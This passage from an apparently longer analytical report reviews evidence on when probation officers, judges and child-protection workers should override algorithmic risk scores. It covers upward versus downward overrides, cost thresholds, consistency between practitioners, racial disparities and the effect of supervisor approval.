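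This looks like the reverse of the bail study, but the choice of cut-off may explain part of the difference. The recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions, so some of the needless cash bail came from the policy that turned scores into recommendations, not necessarily from poor predictions. Angelova and colleagues removed such differences by holding the release rate fixed. Doing the same in Dane County might show that the score ranked people as well as the judge did. The trial is also narrower than the bail study because, as Grimon and Mills note, it evaluated only one judge.

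### Why the results differ

The studies made different comparisons, and this explains much of the apparent conflict.

| Study | Who decides | People with the score, compared with people without it | People with the score, compared with the score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angelova and colleagues | 62 bail judges | Not tested | Misconduct 2.4 points higher |
| Grimon and Mills | Teams of about five | Injury admissions 21% lower, uncertain | Slightly less harm, not significant |
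| Ben-Michael and colleagues | One judge | No significant change | Fewer mistakes at the score's own cut-off |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Hotline workers, sometimes with a supervisor | More investigations above the threshold, fewer below | Harm to children not measured |

The most secure result from the Colorado trial is that people did better with a score than without one. The bail study didn't test this, and its judges may well have done even worse before they had an algorithm. The two studies disagree in the last column, where the bail study has a clear result against human discretion and the Colorado trial has a weak result in favour of it.

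Some of that disagreement probably arises because the scores predicted different things. The bail scores estimated the chance of almost exactly the outcome judges were legally required to prevent. Jailing a defendant prevents that outcome almost completely while the defendant is held, so judges needed little information beyond the score. The Colorado score estimated a child's chance of entering foster care, but the team had to decide whether a visit would help. About 30% of the children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the previous year, and another might have achieved little. A child with a low score and a sudden change at home might have gained much more from an investigation.

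The teams also had better information that wasn't in the score than the judges did. The Colorado score left out the new allegation, which was often the most important fact in the case. A first report of sexual abuse could get a low score even though state law required an investigation. The bail algorithm already used the current charges and criminal record, and judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, so most of what they could add was of little value. But better information can't be the whole explanation, because all the bail judges had similar reports and only a few used the extra facts well.

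Little evidence supports teamwork as the explanation, although five people might notice more than one, and a colleague can question a worker's first impression. Teams made the decisions in both halves of the Colorado trial, so it can't show what individuals would have done. Larger teams didn't clearly reduce harm more than smaller ones. Discussion also doesn't guarantee that anyone uses the score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range.

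Peter Hale's officer, like most of the bail judges, is unlikely to predict risk better than the score does. But the officer must also decide whether more visits would help, which the PCRA doesn't estimate. The Colorado results suggest letting the officer decide how to respond to the score, but they give much less reason to let the officer change it.

### Giving override power to people with a good record

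If 10% of judges beat the algorithm, a court system could in principle let those judges override it and require the rest to follow its recommendations. This would work only if the same judges keep beating the algorithm and the court system can identify them.

Judges' skill seems to last. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, for the 54 judges with at least 100 cases in each. If a judge's earlier record predicted a misconduct rate one point worse than another judge's, relative to the algorithm, the later rate was about 0.7 points worse on average, which luck alone wouldn't produce.

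Identifying the skilled judges is much harder, and the researchers say their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to do it reliably. The average judge in the study decided about 610 cases and released about 500 people. With a misconduct rate near 16%, chance can move a judge's observed rate by about 3 percentage points in either direction. That is larger than the better judges' average advantage over the algorithm, which was 1.5 points.

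Even a fairly good test for choosing which judges may override the algorithm would make many mistakes, because so few judges are better than the algorithm. Suppose 10 out of 100 judges are better, and the test passes 70% of them and 15% of the others. It would give override power to 7 judges who are better than the algorithm and about 14 who aren't. Decisions would still be better than if every judge had that power. But they might be worse than if no judge had it, unless most of the 14 decided nearly as well as the algorithm.

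Choosing people by their background wouldn't solve this. Judges' performance had no clear relationship with their years of experience, a law degree or time as a prosecutor. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but this was the only statistically significant result among the eight characteristics tested. With eight tests, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about a third of the time.

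Judging a probation officer's overrides would be even harder. The agency would need about 100 overrides from low to low/moderate to distinguish an arrest rate of 7% from the 12% that would justify them. An officer who made ten a year would take ten years to reach that number, and the agency would have to wait two more years to see whether the last people were arrested. Officers also don't receive cases at random, so one who supervises mostly people with drug problems will have a different record from a colleague who doesn't, even if both have the same judgement.

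An officer without override power could earn it by recording the score changes they would make, without the agency acting on them. The agency would also have to watch for unequal treatment. The economist Alex Albright found that judges followed lenient recommendations unevenly, which widened the bail gap between Black and white defendants with the same scores.

Testing the reasons for overrides would be more practical than testing the people who make them. Even a reason that officers gave in only 5% of the discretionary overrides in the 2020 federal study would cover about 660 cases, enough to estimate an arrest rate of around 15% to within 3 percentage points. The agency could then allow overrides only for reasons that had identified riskier people. Angelova and colleagues similarly suggest adding to the algorithm the facts that the best judges use, so that defendants benefit from them whichever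 judge hears the case.

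## Upward and downward adjustment compared

An officer who is unsure about Peter Hale could rate his risk too low or too high. If the officer leaves him at low and he commits another fraud, there will be a victim, an arrest and a file naming the person who decided against closer supervision. If the officer raises him to low/moderate and he would not have offended anyway, he will keep some appointments he didn't need, and a year without an arrest will look like a success.

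This difference is the usual explanation for why most overrides are upward, as 98% were in the 2016 federal study. The explanation is plausible, but researchers have rarely tested it.

### Why most overrides go up

Upward overrides outnumber downward ones partly because people at the lowest risk level can only move up, and because policy lists mostly direct officers to raise people's levels. These two facts don't explain the whole imbalance. In data that Cohen and colleagues published in 2016, 826 people with discretionary overrides had scored low/moderate or moderate, so their officers could have moved them either way. The officers moved about 90% of them up.

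The best evidence that blame matters comes from bail courts in Kentucky. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied judges who already saw an algorithm's rating of each defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, the state added a recommendation not to require money bail from anyone rated low or moderate. The algorithm's risk calculation did not change, so judges who were already using the ratings learned nothing new about any defendant.

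The recommendation still made judges more lenient. Albright estimates that it increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off for high risk, after allowing for judges who began considering the ratings only when the new policy required it. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with only misdemeanour charges and no risk factors, whose low risk was obvious without an algorithm.

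Albright argues that following the recommendation protected judges, because whoever designed it would share the blame if the defendant committed a crime. The results fit this explanation, but Albright didn't measure blame directly. Judges may also have followed the recommendation because they thought it expressed what the state wanted.

Fear of blame cannot be the main cause everywhere, because it would lead officers to raise most of the levels they change, and some groups lower more than they raise. Assessors did so in one of the Quebec studies, as did parole officers in a Georgia study discussed below. Among people whose scores put them at the middle of Georgia's three levels, officers lowered 943 and raised 570. Georgia's officers presumably dislike blame as much as federal officers do, so other things must also affect whether officers raise or lower levels.

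Workload is one possible explanation for the difference. The National Institute of Justice's *Putting the results into context* reports that Georgia capped its specialised caseloads at 50 people per officer, while other caseloads averaged 123. With so few places at the top, officers could not keep moving people up. Workload may have had the opposite effect in the federal system, where some officers gave location monitoring as a reason for raising a person's level.

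Fear of blame is therefore probably part of the explanation, but nobody knows how large a part. An agency could find out by telling officers in randomly chosen offices that it will take responsibility for any downward override that meets written conditions. If those officers then made many more downward overrides than officers elsewhere, fear of blame had been holding them back.

### When a higher level is worth its cost

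Under the rule used earlier for grave harms, closer supervision is justified when *p* × *e* × *h* is greater than *c*. Here *p* is the chance of harm, *e* is the share of harm that supervision prevents, *h* is the severity of the harm, and *c* is the expense and burden of the supervision, including the burden on the person. The rule comes from comparing the outcomes an agency can expect at each level of supervision.

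The expected harm is *p* × *h* if the level stays the same. Raising the level reduces it to *p* × (1 − *e*) × *h* but adds *c*, which the agency and the person bear. The total is lower with the raised level exactly when the rule is met.

Suppose a new fraud by Hale would cost his victims $40,000, a year of supervision at the next level would cost $600, and closer supervision prevents 10% of such frauds. If his chance of committing one is 20%, based on his sister's report, raising his level prevents an expected $800 of harm and is worthwhile. If his chance is only 7%, raising his level prevents an expected $280 of harm, which is less than the supervision costs.

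Dividing both sides of the rule by *e* × *h* gives the lowest chance of harm that justifies the higher level. With the same costs, it depends heavily on how well supervision works:

| Share of harm prevented | Chance of harm needed to justify the higher level |
|---|---|
| 20% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 5% | 30% |
| None | No chance is high enough |

Arguments about overrides usually concern *p*, but *e* matters just as much, and agencies know less about it. LaForest-Tucker (2024), in *Parole Supervision on the Margins*, estimated *e* for parole in Pennsylvania, where a risk score determines how often people meet their parole officer. People just above and just below a cut-off are nearly alike but get different supervision, so a sudden change in outcomes at the cut-off is probably due to the supervision.

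Moving from one meeting every three months to one a month reduced recidivism by about 10%, but moving from one a month to two increased it by about 5%. Recidivism here includes returns to prison for breaking parole rules as well as new arrests, and people who must attend more meetings have more chances to miss one. If closer supervision makes things worse overall, *e* is negative, and even a very high risk doesn't justify it.

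Other studies have found no effect. Georgiou (2014), in *Does increased post-release supervision of criminal offenders reduce recidivism?*, made a similar comparison in Washington State, where, according to LaForest-Tucker, closer supervision made no difference at either of two cut-offs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Impact of Intensive Supervision on the Recidivism* reports a trial that randomly assigned 447 higher-risk people to intensive probation and 385 to standard probation. The intensive group had more office visits, home visits and drug tests, but a year later the two groups had offended equally often. In Minnesota, by contrast, intensive supervision after prison reduced reoffending, though it also sent more people back to prison for breaking the rules.

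These are averages, and an officer may have a special reason to think supervision will work on Hale. But the officer needs both that reason and a reason to think Hale is dangerous.

The rule applies equally to downward changes. Lowering someone's level saves *c* but gives up *p* × *e* × *h* of protection, so it is worthwhile whenever raising that person from the lower level would not be.

An officer's own incentives favour upward adjustment. Suppose the officer would suffer 100 units of blame if Hale offended while classified as low, but only 20 if he offended while classified as low/moderate, because the officer would have taken documented precautions. The extra visits take 2 units of effort. If Hale has a 7% chance of offending, the officer's expected loss is 7 units if he stays at low and 3.4 if he is raised, even if the visits prevent nothing. This officer is better off raising anyone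 with more than a 2.5% chance of offending, whereas the agency's threshold is 15% if supervision prevents 10% of offences.

### When places are limited

The example has so far assumed that the agency can add supervision whenever it is worth $600, but often it can't. Suppose the intensive caseload is full, and raising Hale means moving out another man, who has a 35% chance of committing an equally costly offence. Supervising Hale prevents an expected $800 of harm, but supervising the other man prevents $1,400. The swap therefore increases expected harm by $600, even though raising Hale would have been worthwhile if a place had been free.

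The agency pays for a supervision place whoever fills it, so the cost of supervision doesn't affect this comparison. The agency should give its places to the people who would benefit most, which are those with the highest *p* × *e* × *h*. An officer who considers only Hale's file can't tell whether Hale is one of them.

In practice, officers may just see everyone else a little less often rather than formally move anyone out. In the 2016 federal study, overrides doubled the share of people at the highest level, from 5.7% to 11.4%, so half the people at that level were there because of an override. About 11% of those moved up by an override had a new arrest within a year, compared with 32% of those whose scores put them at that level.

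In the study, officers had about 6,700 more contacts a month with people they moved to a higher risk level than they would have had at the average rate for those people's original levels, which was about 6% of all contacts. Those extra contacts could have given everyone who scored high about two more a month, on top of the 3.3 they already had.

This calculation probably overstates the effect of the overrides, because some people convicted of sex offences would have needed extra contacts at any level. The results from Pennsylvania also suggest that more contacts may not have helped the people who scored high. But the extra contacts took hours away from other work, and 38% of them were with people who had moved straight from low to high. Only 4.2% of that group had a new arrest within a year.

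### Parole officers in Georgia

*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examines whether an override changes what people go on to do, whereas most studies of overrides test whether the adjusted level predicts better. Powell works for the Georgia agency that supervises people on parole, and the data cover people released from the state's prisons between 2013 and 2015.

Georgia's risk score runs from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 5 lead to standard supervision, 6 to 8 to high, and 9 or 10 to specialised. Assamidanov and Powell focused on the 8,352 people with scores on either side of a cut-off (5, 6, 8 or 9). They say that the agency assigned officers to people at random, which would give strict and lenient officers similar mixes of people.

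Officers almost certainly raised the level for 941 of these people and lowered it for 1,254. The paper's text swaps these two figures, but its breakdown by recommended level has them this way round, and only this version fits the averages reported for the whole group. The table shows how many people in each group had a new arrest within three years.

| Level recommended by the score | Level kept | Officer raised it | Officer lowered it |
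|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.5% of 1,771 | 51.8% of 371 | Not possible |
| High | 63.3% of 2,979 | 56.3% of 570 | 62.4% of 943 |
| Specialised | 68.1% of 1,407 | Not possible | 66.6% of 311 |

Assamidanov and Powell then used several methods to adjust for differences between the groups. People whose levels officers raised were 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points less likely to have a new arrest than people whose levels stayed the same. For people whose levels officers lowered, the estimates ranged from 1.5 points more likely to 1.1 points less likely, and none was clearly different from zero. They conclude that upward overrides reduce reoffending and that downward overrides save resources without increasing it.

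If officers can pick out people who will benefit from closer supervision, that would be a strong argument for upward overrides, even if the overrides make risk levels less accurate as forecasts. But the analysis doesn't make good use of either feature that could have shown that officers can do this.

Random assignment to officers would let researchers compare people whose officer often raises levels with people whose officer rarely does. Angelova and colleagues compared bail judges in much this way. The main Georgia analysis doesn't include which officer each person had. It compares people whose levels officers chose to raise with people whose levels they chose to leave unchanged, and random assignment to officers doesn't make those two groups alike.

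The cut-offs have the same problem. Researchers could compare everyone who scored 5 with everyone who scored 6, whatever their final level, as LaForest-Tucker did in Pennsylvania. Assamidanov and Powell found that people on either side of the cut-offs had similar backgrounds, but then used the cut-offs only to decide which cases to include.

The result therefore depends on how similar the two groups were otherwise, and they differed in many ways. People whose risk scores officers raised had more arrests for violence and had spent longer in prison than people whose scores officers didn't change. But they were also about a year older and had fewer past arrests for felonies, property crimes and drugs, all of which suggest a lower chance of a new arrest.

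Assamidanov and Powell argue that any remaining bias makes upward overrides look less effective than they are, because officers raise the people they think are riskier. That would be true if officers judged risk well, but the federal studies found that their discretionary judgements were only slightly better than chance, and no better than chance for sex offences. Officers may be raising people with violent histories because their crimes are frightening, while people with long records of theft and drug offences are arrested more often. In line with this, the estimated benefit fell from 8.0 to 6.0 points when the researchers accounted for criminal history.

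Sex offences could also explain part of the result. Officers were more likely to move people up if they had certain parole conditions, such as electronic monitoring or no contact with a victim. In the National Institute of Justice's version of what appears to be the same data, a single entry covers these conditions and sex offender registration. People convicted of sex offences often have low rates of new arrest, so if Georgia sent many of them to specialised supervision, the group moved up would have had fewer arrests even if supervision had no effect. The difference was largest among people moved from high to specialised. Among those moved up from standard, it was 2.7 points before any adjustment, which could easily be due to chance.

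The smaller specialised caseloads may also have helped people, and the data can't separate the two explanations. The study is some evidence that upward overrides might reduce reoffending, but it is weaker than the comparisons at cut-offs in Pennsylvania and Washington.

The study found "no detectable effect" of downward overrides, meaning that it couldn't distinguish the effect from zero, so there may still have been one. In the simplest analysis, the plausible range runs from a decrease of 0.8 percentage points in the share of people newly arrested to an increase of 3.8. At the top of that range, the downward overrides would have led to about 48 more arrests among the 1,254 people who received them. The analysis that adjusted for the most factors gives a more reassuring range, from a decrease of 3.3 points to an increase of 1.1. But some of those factors, such as employment and drug tests,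 came after the override and may have been part of its effect.

Officers' choices of whom to lower could also hide some harm from lighter supervision. Suppose they correctly chose people who were doing well, and 58% of them would have been arrested again at their original level. If lighter supervision raised that to 63%, the group's rate would match everyone else's. Based on their records, though, the people officers lowered looked riskier than those who kept their level. They had more felony arrests, and 14% had previously had parole revoked, compared with 8%, so it is encouraging that they did no worse.

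The outcome measure also counts every new arrest equally, whether for shoplifting or serious assault. Lowering people's levels in Georgia doesn't seem to have caused a large rise in arrests, but we can't tell from the study whether it led to a small increase in serious crimes. The latest version is a chapter in Assamidanov's doctoral dissertation, *Essays on Crime and Law* (2024). Its abstract repeats the finding about closer supervision but doesn't mention downward overrides.

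### Rules that treat the directions differently

Some agencies' rules, such as California's child protection manual, allow only upward overrides. The cost rule supports this where the harm is extreme. If an injury to a baby is valued at $2 million, and extra visits cost $2,000 and prevent a tenth of such injuries, the visits are worthwhile when the chance of injury is above 1%. Few families that come to an agency's attention after a serious injury will have a risk clearly below 1%, so a worker who wants to lower the risk level will usually be wrong.

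However, a ban on downward overrides works badly when places are limited. Suppose an agency has 100 places at the highest level, all full, and its workers correctly identify ten people who should move up and ten who should move down. If they can make both changes, the right 100 people get the places. If they can only move people up, 110 people share 100 places, and the ten who need them most get less than they should. The ban can then reduce the protection it was meant to guarantee, unless reassessments quickly move people down.

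Such a ban also prevents an agency from learning whether its staff could lower levels accurately. The federal system allows downward overrides, but officers use them so rarely that there is very little evidence. In the 2016 study, officers moved 62 people from low/moderate to low, and four of them had a new arrest within a year. They moved 20 from moderate to low/moderate, and two had a new arrest. Both rates were closer to the average for the new level than for the old one, which was not true of the upward overrides. But one or two more arrests would have changed this result.

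A milder rule would allow decreases but require more senior approval for them than for increases. The argument for it is that lowering a person's level takes protection away from possible victims, who have no say in the decision. Overworked officers also have a selfish reason to lower levels, since it means fewer visits. In an agency like Georgia's, where officers lower many people's levels, a second opinion could catch decisions made to reduce workload.

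Requiring extra approval to lower a risk level would prevent few mistakes in the federal system, where officers lowered the level of only 94 of the 58,524 people in the study. It would further discourage officers from lowering levels, which they already avoid, and would do nothing about the thousands of people whose levels they raised.

The opposite proposal is to make increases harder, because they restrict people's liberty. Hale can't refuse closer supervision, and if he breaks one of its rules he could go to prison without committing a new crime. In Pennsylvania, LaForest-Tucker found that each extra parole condition, such as a curfew, increased the chance of a return to prison for breaking parole rules by about 10%, with no clear effect on new arrests or employment. *The Impacts of Parole Supervision* found that when Illinois cut some people's parole from 12 months to 6, fewer went back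 to prison for breaking the rules, and returns for new crimes did not increase. That reform made supervision shorter, not less intensive, but its results also suggest that some supervision restricts people without protecting anyone.

Some dangers can't wait for approval. If Hale had threatened to hurt his sister, his officer should be able to act that afternoon. An agency could let urgent increases take effect at once and expire after a week or two unless someone approves them. Victims of preventable crimes lose liberty too, which is a good reason to count the harm to them fully in *h*, but their loss doesn't justify closer supervision that fails to prevent the crime.

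Some increases don't restrict anyone much. If the only effect of a higher level is to offer Hale a place on a course he wants, there is little reason to require more approval for it than for a decrease. The strictness of the check could depend on what the change does. An officer would then need stronger grounds to impose a curfew than to offer help, and stronger grounds to stop monitoring a man who has threatened his partner than to cancel some of Hale's appointments.

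## Consistency between practitioners and the effect of a manager's approval

Peter Hale's risk level may depend on which officer gets his file. Suppose Morris and Novak work in the same office. Both would score Hale at 5 and hear the same report from his sister. Morris rarely changes a level and would leave him at low. Novak raises the level of anyone who worries her and would move him to low/moderate. If Novak gets the file, Hale has more appointments, and more chances to miss one, only because of how the office assigned its cases.

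Consistency means that similar cases get similar levels, whoever assesses them. Consistent levels can still be inaccurate. If both officers raised every fraud case to high, they would treat Hale identically, but both would be wrong about most of the people they raised. If Novak can spot the few people who are planning new offences and Morris can't, making Novak behave like Morris would make the office more consistent but less accurate. Still, when two officers would put the same person at different levels, one level must be a worse forecast than the other, so inconsistency is a good reason to look more closely.

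Override rates are a poor measure of consistency. If Morris and Novak each overrode 10 of the same 100 files but picked different ones, their override rates would match, yet they would disagree about 20 people. A high rate of agreement can also mislead, because much of it may be due to chance. If each officer picked 10% of the files at random, they would still agree on about 82% of them, because both would leave 81% unchanged (0.9 × 0.9) and both would override 1% (0.1 × 0.1). Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the two officers agreed on 90% of the files, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

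### How much practitioners differ

Some differences between practitioners never appear as overrides. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial services in the US, 48 of them in Virginia, where every pretrial agency uses the same risk tool. Officers there can formally override the tool's recommendation if they justify it to the court in writing. Many interviewees also told Riley that they changed the tool's inputs or outputs, sometimes without leaving a record.

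The Virginia tool's employment item shows how much discretion officers have in scoring. A defendant meets it by working 20 hours a week or by being the main carer for a child or another adult. One officer thought the item was about whether work gave structure to someone's time, so he didn't care whether the person paid tax on the earnings. A stricter colleague might count the same person as unemployed, and neither officer would record an override.

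Some defendants never get a score. Virginia's officers interview defendants in jail, and some officers suspected that jail staff, to avoid the trouble of arranging an interview, falsely reported that the defendant had declined. A judge may then treat the missing score as a refusal to cooperate.

A practitioner's experience and state of mind also seem to matter. Schaefer and Williamson (2018), in *Probation and Parole Officers' Compliance With Case Management Tools*, surveyed probation and parole staff and found that they fairly often departed from the tools' procedures and recommendations. Departures were more likely among staff who had served longer, felt emotionally exhausted, or felt detached from the people they supervised. A survey like this can't show that exhaustion causes the departures, but Hale's level shouldn't depend on whether an officer is exhausted.

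*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) reports a similar pattern at a child abuse hotline. Senior workers were far more likely than newer ones to send a report for investigation, even when the risk score and other features of the case were the same. Newer workers followed the score more closely. We can't tell from this which group made better decisions. Workers with long service might have learned when a score is wrong, or they might just be more confident.

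### Override rates by race and gender

In their 2016 federal study, Cohen and colleagues also reported override rates for different demographic groups:

| Group | Any override | Policy override | Discretionary override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 10.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Women | 5.6% | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| White | 11.1% | 8.0% | 3.1% |
| Black | 6.4% | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| Other races | 11.8% | 9.7% | 2.1% |
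| Hispanic | 5.3% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| Not Hispanic | 10.7% | 7.6% | 3.1% |

Men's scores were overridden nearly twice as often as women's, and white people's nearly twice as often as Black people's. Almost all of both gaps came from policy overrides, which mostly concerned sex offences. For discretionary overrides, where an officer's own leanings can have the most influence, the gap was 0.2 percentage points between men and women and 0.3 between white and Black people.

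That is reassuring, but the comparison mixes people with different original scores. Officers used discretionary overrides for 4.3% of people who scored low and 1.9% of those who scored moderate. A group with more low scorers should therefore have a higher override rate, and two groups with equal rates could still be treated differently at the same score. To check for this, an agency would have to compare the groups within each original risk level.

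A comparison of override rates by race would also have to distinguish upward from downward overrides. Nearly all federal overrides were upward, so the higher rate for white people means that a larger share of them were supervised more closely than their scores indicated. In an agency that mostly lowers levels, the same gap would mean that a larger share of white people were supervised less closely than their scores indicated.

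### How Kentucky's judges widened a gap

Practitioners in Kentucky's bail courts have treated people with the same score differently. Before June 2011, Black and white defendants whose scores put them at low or moderate risk got lenient bail decisions at similar rates. The state then began recommending no money bail for all of them, and white defendants became about 10 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to get a lenient decision. In the March 2024 version of the study, Albright estimates that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants.

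Following the recommendations automatically would still have left Black defendants 3.3 percentage points less likely to get lenient bail with all risk levels combined, because their scores were higher on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

Most of the difference came from variation between judges, rather than from individual judges treating Black and white defendants differently. When Albright allowed for each judge's own response to the recommendation, the racial difference in its effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Kentucky's judges usually work in the same county for years, and the judges who saw more Black defendants changed their decisions less in response to it.

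Suppose two judges each see 1,000 defendants and treat Black and white defendants exactly alike. The first judge, who sees 50 Black defendants, often follows the recommendation and grants lenient bail to 60% of all defendants. The second, who sees 300 Black defendants, follows it less often and grants lenient bail to 40%. Across the two courts, 52% of white defendants get lenient bail, but only 43% of Black defendants do.

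Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may have expected the recommendation to protect them less from criticism. This is hard to confirm, because the link with the share of Black defendants was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for whether a county was rural. Whatever the cause, an auditor who checked each judge's decisions for racial differences would have missed most of the gap, and would have had to compare judges with one another to find it.

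### How Allegheny's workers narrowed one

Child protection workers in Allegheny County seem to have narrowed a racial gap in investigation rates by going against risk scores. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the decisions workers made from 2016 to 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more out of 20. After the county sent the researchers corrected data, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison. The table gives the corrected investigation rates, with the originally reported gap in the last column.

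| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap | Gap before the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points | 11.3 points |
| Workers who could see the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points | 9 points |
| The score alone (imaginary) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points | 20 points |

Cheng and colleagues also observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors. They concluded that the staff narrowed the gap by weighing everything they knew about a report and allowing for the algorithm's limitations. For about 22% of all Black children in the original data, the imaginary policy would have led to an investigation but staff did not open one. Staff did not simply go easier on Black families, though, because they investigated another 13% who would not have been investigated under the policy.

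Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that the comparison is "purely theoretical", because the county never designed the tool to work without people. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to develop the tool. The objection is fair if the question is what the county should do next. But measuring how the workers' departures from the score affected the gap requires comparing their decisions with what the score would have produced.

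The choice of cut-off is a more serious problem. In the corrected data, the imaginary policy would have investigated about 59% of the Black and white children, while workers investigated about 47%, and a policy that investigates more families may have a wider gap for that reason alone. But the gap would still have been wider than the workers' under a much stricter policy of investigating only the children whom the tool labelled mandatory. The county would then have investigated 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, a gap of 11.7 points.

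The correction did overturn a result about accuracy. In the first analysis, the score alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. In the second, the workers were right for 50.4% and the score for 48.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a clear conclusion about which was more accurate. The study is therefore evidence that workers made investigation rates more equal, but not that they made better decisions.

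Rittenhouse and colleagues asked whether introducing the tool had changed the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children. They used 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019, leaving out the abuse allegations that state law required the county to investigate. Before the tool was introduced, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving white children. Afterwards, the gap fell by 3.3 points. Among reports with the same score and similar features, it fell from 6.4 points to 3.3.

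These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues. The gap when workers use the score can be smaller than both the gap the score alone would produce and the gap workers had without it. The fall in Stapleton and colleagues' corrected data is much smaller, from 7.8 points to 7.1, but they counted children instead of reports and covered a shorter period.

Racial gaps also varied less from worker to worker once they had the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues found this among 29 workers who had handled at least 20 calls both before and after it arrived. Accuracy doesn't seem to have suffered. The share of reports that the county didn't investigate and that were followed within six months by a child's removal to foster care fell from 1.5% to 1.2% for white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children. The narrowing of the overall racial gap partly reversed in later years, but it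 lasted among the highest-scoring reports.

The Colorado trial provides weaker evidence. Grimon and Mills found that showing teams the score reduced the racial gap in investigations of low-scoring children, but Black children made up only about 4% of the children involved with the agency there.

Kentucky's judges decided alone in separate counties, while Allegheny's hotline workers sat in one office and supervisors made the final decisions. Shared supervision may have helped make the workers more consistent with one another, but the two places differed in too many other ways to be sure.

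### What approval can do

Requiring a manager to approve each override can affect the decision at several points. Novak knows that her supervisor will read her reasons, so she may not request an override she can't defend. If she does request one, a second person considers the case. The request also leaves a record that someone can check later, and if Hale offends, the supervisor shares responsibility for the risk level they agreed on.

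A supervisor's review helps only if the supervisor can tell justified requests from unjustified ones. Suppose officers make 100 override requests, of which 30 are justified. If the supervisor approves 95% of them regardless of merit, or refuses half at random, the share of approved overrides that are justified stays at 30%. If the supervisor approves 90% of the justified requests and half of the unjustified ones, 27 justified and 35 unjustified overrides are approved, and the justified share rises to 44%. To raise it above half without refusing more justified requests, the supervisor would have to refuse more than 61% of the unjustified ones.

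The supervisor can't do that if he sees only what Novak chose to write. If her request says that Hale's sister gave a credible account of a new fraud, he will probably agree, but his agreement isn't evidence that the sister is right. He adds more if he asks what the sister saw, or if he reads the file and picks a level before looking at Novak's recommendation. Allegheny's supervisors can do some of this. Cheng and colleagues describe them correcting caseworkers' reports and sending someone to gather missing information before they decide.

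Approval can also become a formality. A busy supervisor who trusts his staff may sign every override without checking the case properly, and officers may take less care because they assume he is checking.

If a request takes an hour to write, that effort may deter Novak from making good requests as well as weak ones, especially requests to lower someone's level. Officers can also avoid the approval rule. The people Riley interviewed knew how to get a different result without a formal override, so a stricter rule could reduce recorded overrides while making the scores less reliable.

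Sharing responsibility with a supervisor might make officers less cautious about lowering a person's risk level. Kentucky's judges became more lenient when a recommendation gave them some protection from blame, and a supervisor's signature could give officers similar protection. But if the supervisor is just as afraid of blame, requiring approval could make reductions rarer, because both people must agree.

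Finally, approval takes time, so an agency can exempt urgent increases and set deadlines for the rest. Los Angeles County DCFS's *Submission and Approval of Structured Decision Making (SDM) Tools* (2022) requires social workers to complete the hotline assessment before the end of their shift and supervisors to approve it within one calendar day.

### What the evidence on approval can show

Federal overrides made the risk levels less accurate, even though a supervising officer had approved every one and the policy guide said overrides should be relatively rare. Both discretionary overrides and sex offence overrides reduced accuracy, but the sex offence overrides are an unfair test of approval because the supervisors who approved them were following the agency's policy.

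Approval is therefore not enough to make overrides accurate. But the researchers could study only the overrides that took effect, so their results don't show what would have happened without approval. The 3,121 overrides that officers labelled discretionary in the 2016 study might have come from 3,150 requests or from 6,000. If supervisors turned down thousands of worse requests, approval did a lot of good. The data also exclude any requests that officers held back because they expected a refusal.

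Allegheny's rule for high scores comes closer to a test of the effect of a manager's approval. Investigation is the default for these reports, and staff need a supervisor's approval to decide against it. For some low-scoring reports about older children, the system recommends no investigation, but staff can investigate anyway without special approval. Rittenhouse and colleagues found the largest changes where approval was required. Among the highest-scoring reports, the investigation rate rose and the racial gap fell by 6 points, or 65%.

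The county introduced the default, the approval rule and the tool together, so the effect can't be credited to the approval rule alone. Supervisors already reviewed caseworkers' recommendations, so the new rule added a recommended answer and a duty to document the reasons for rejecting it, not a second reviewer. According to Cheng and colleagues, supervisors still decided against investigating 21% of the children with a mandatory label.

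To isolate the effect of a manager's approval, we would need to compare offices that use the same tool and differ only in whether they require approval. Neither the federal nor the Allegheny data allow that comparison. Oregon's records might help, since each county there can choose whether to require a supervisor's approval. But a county that chose to require it might also have better-trained staff, or might have tightened its rules after a scandal.

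### How agencies check overrides

His Majesty's Prison and Probation Service has recently cut back on routine approval by managers in England and Wales. Its *Management Oversight Policy Framework* (2025, reissued February 2026) replaced the old rules on when a manager must countersign an assessment made with OASys, the service's main tool. A countersignature covers the whole assessment, including the plan for managing the person's risk, not just a change of risk level. The service wants managers to concentrate on the quality of their staff instead of checking each case.

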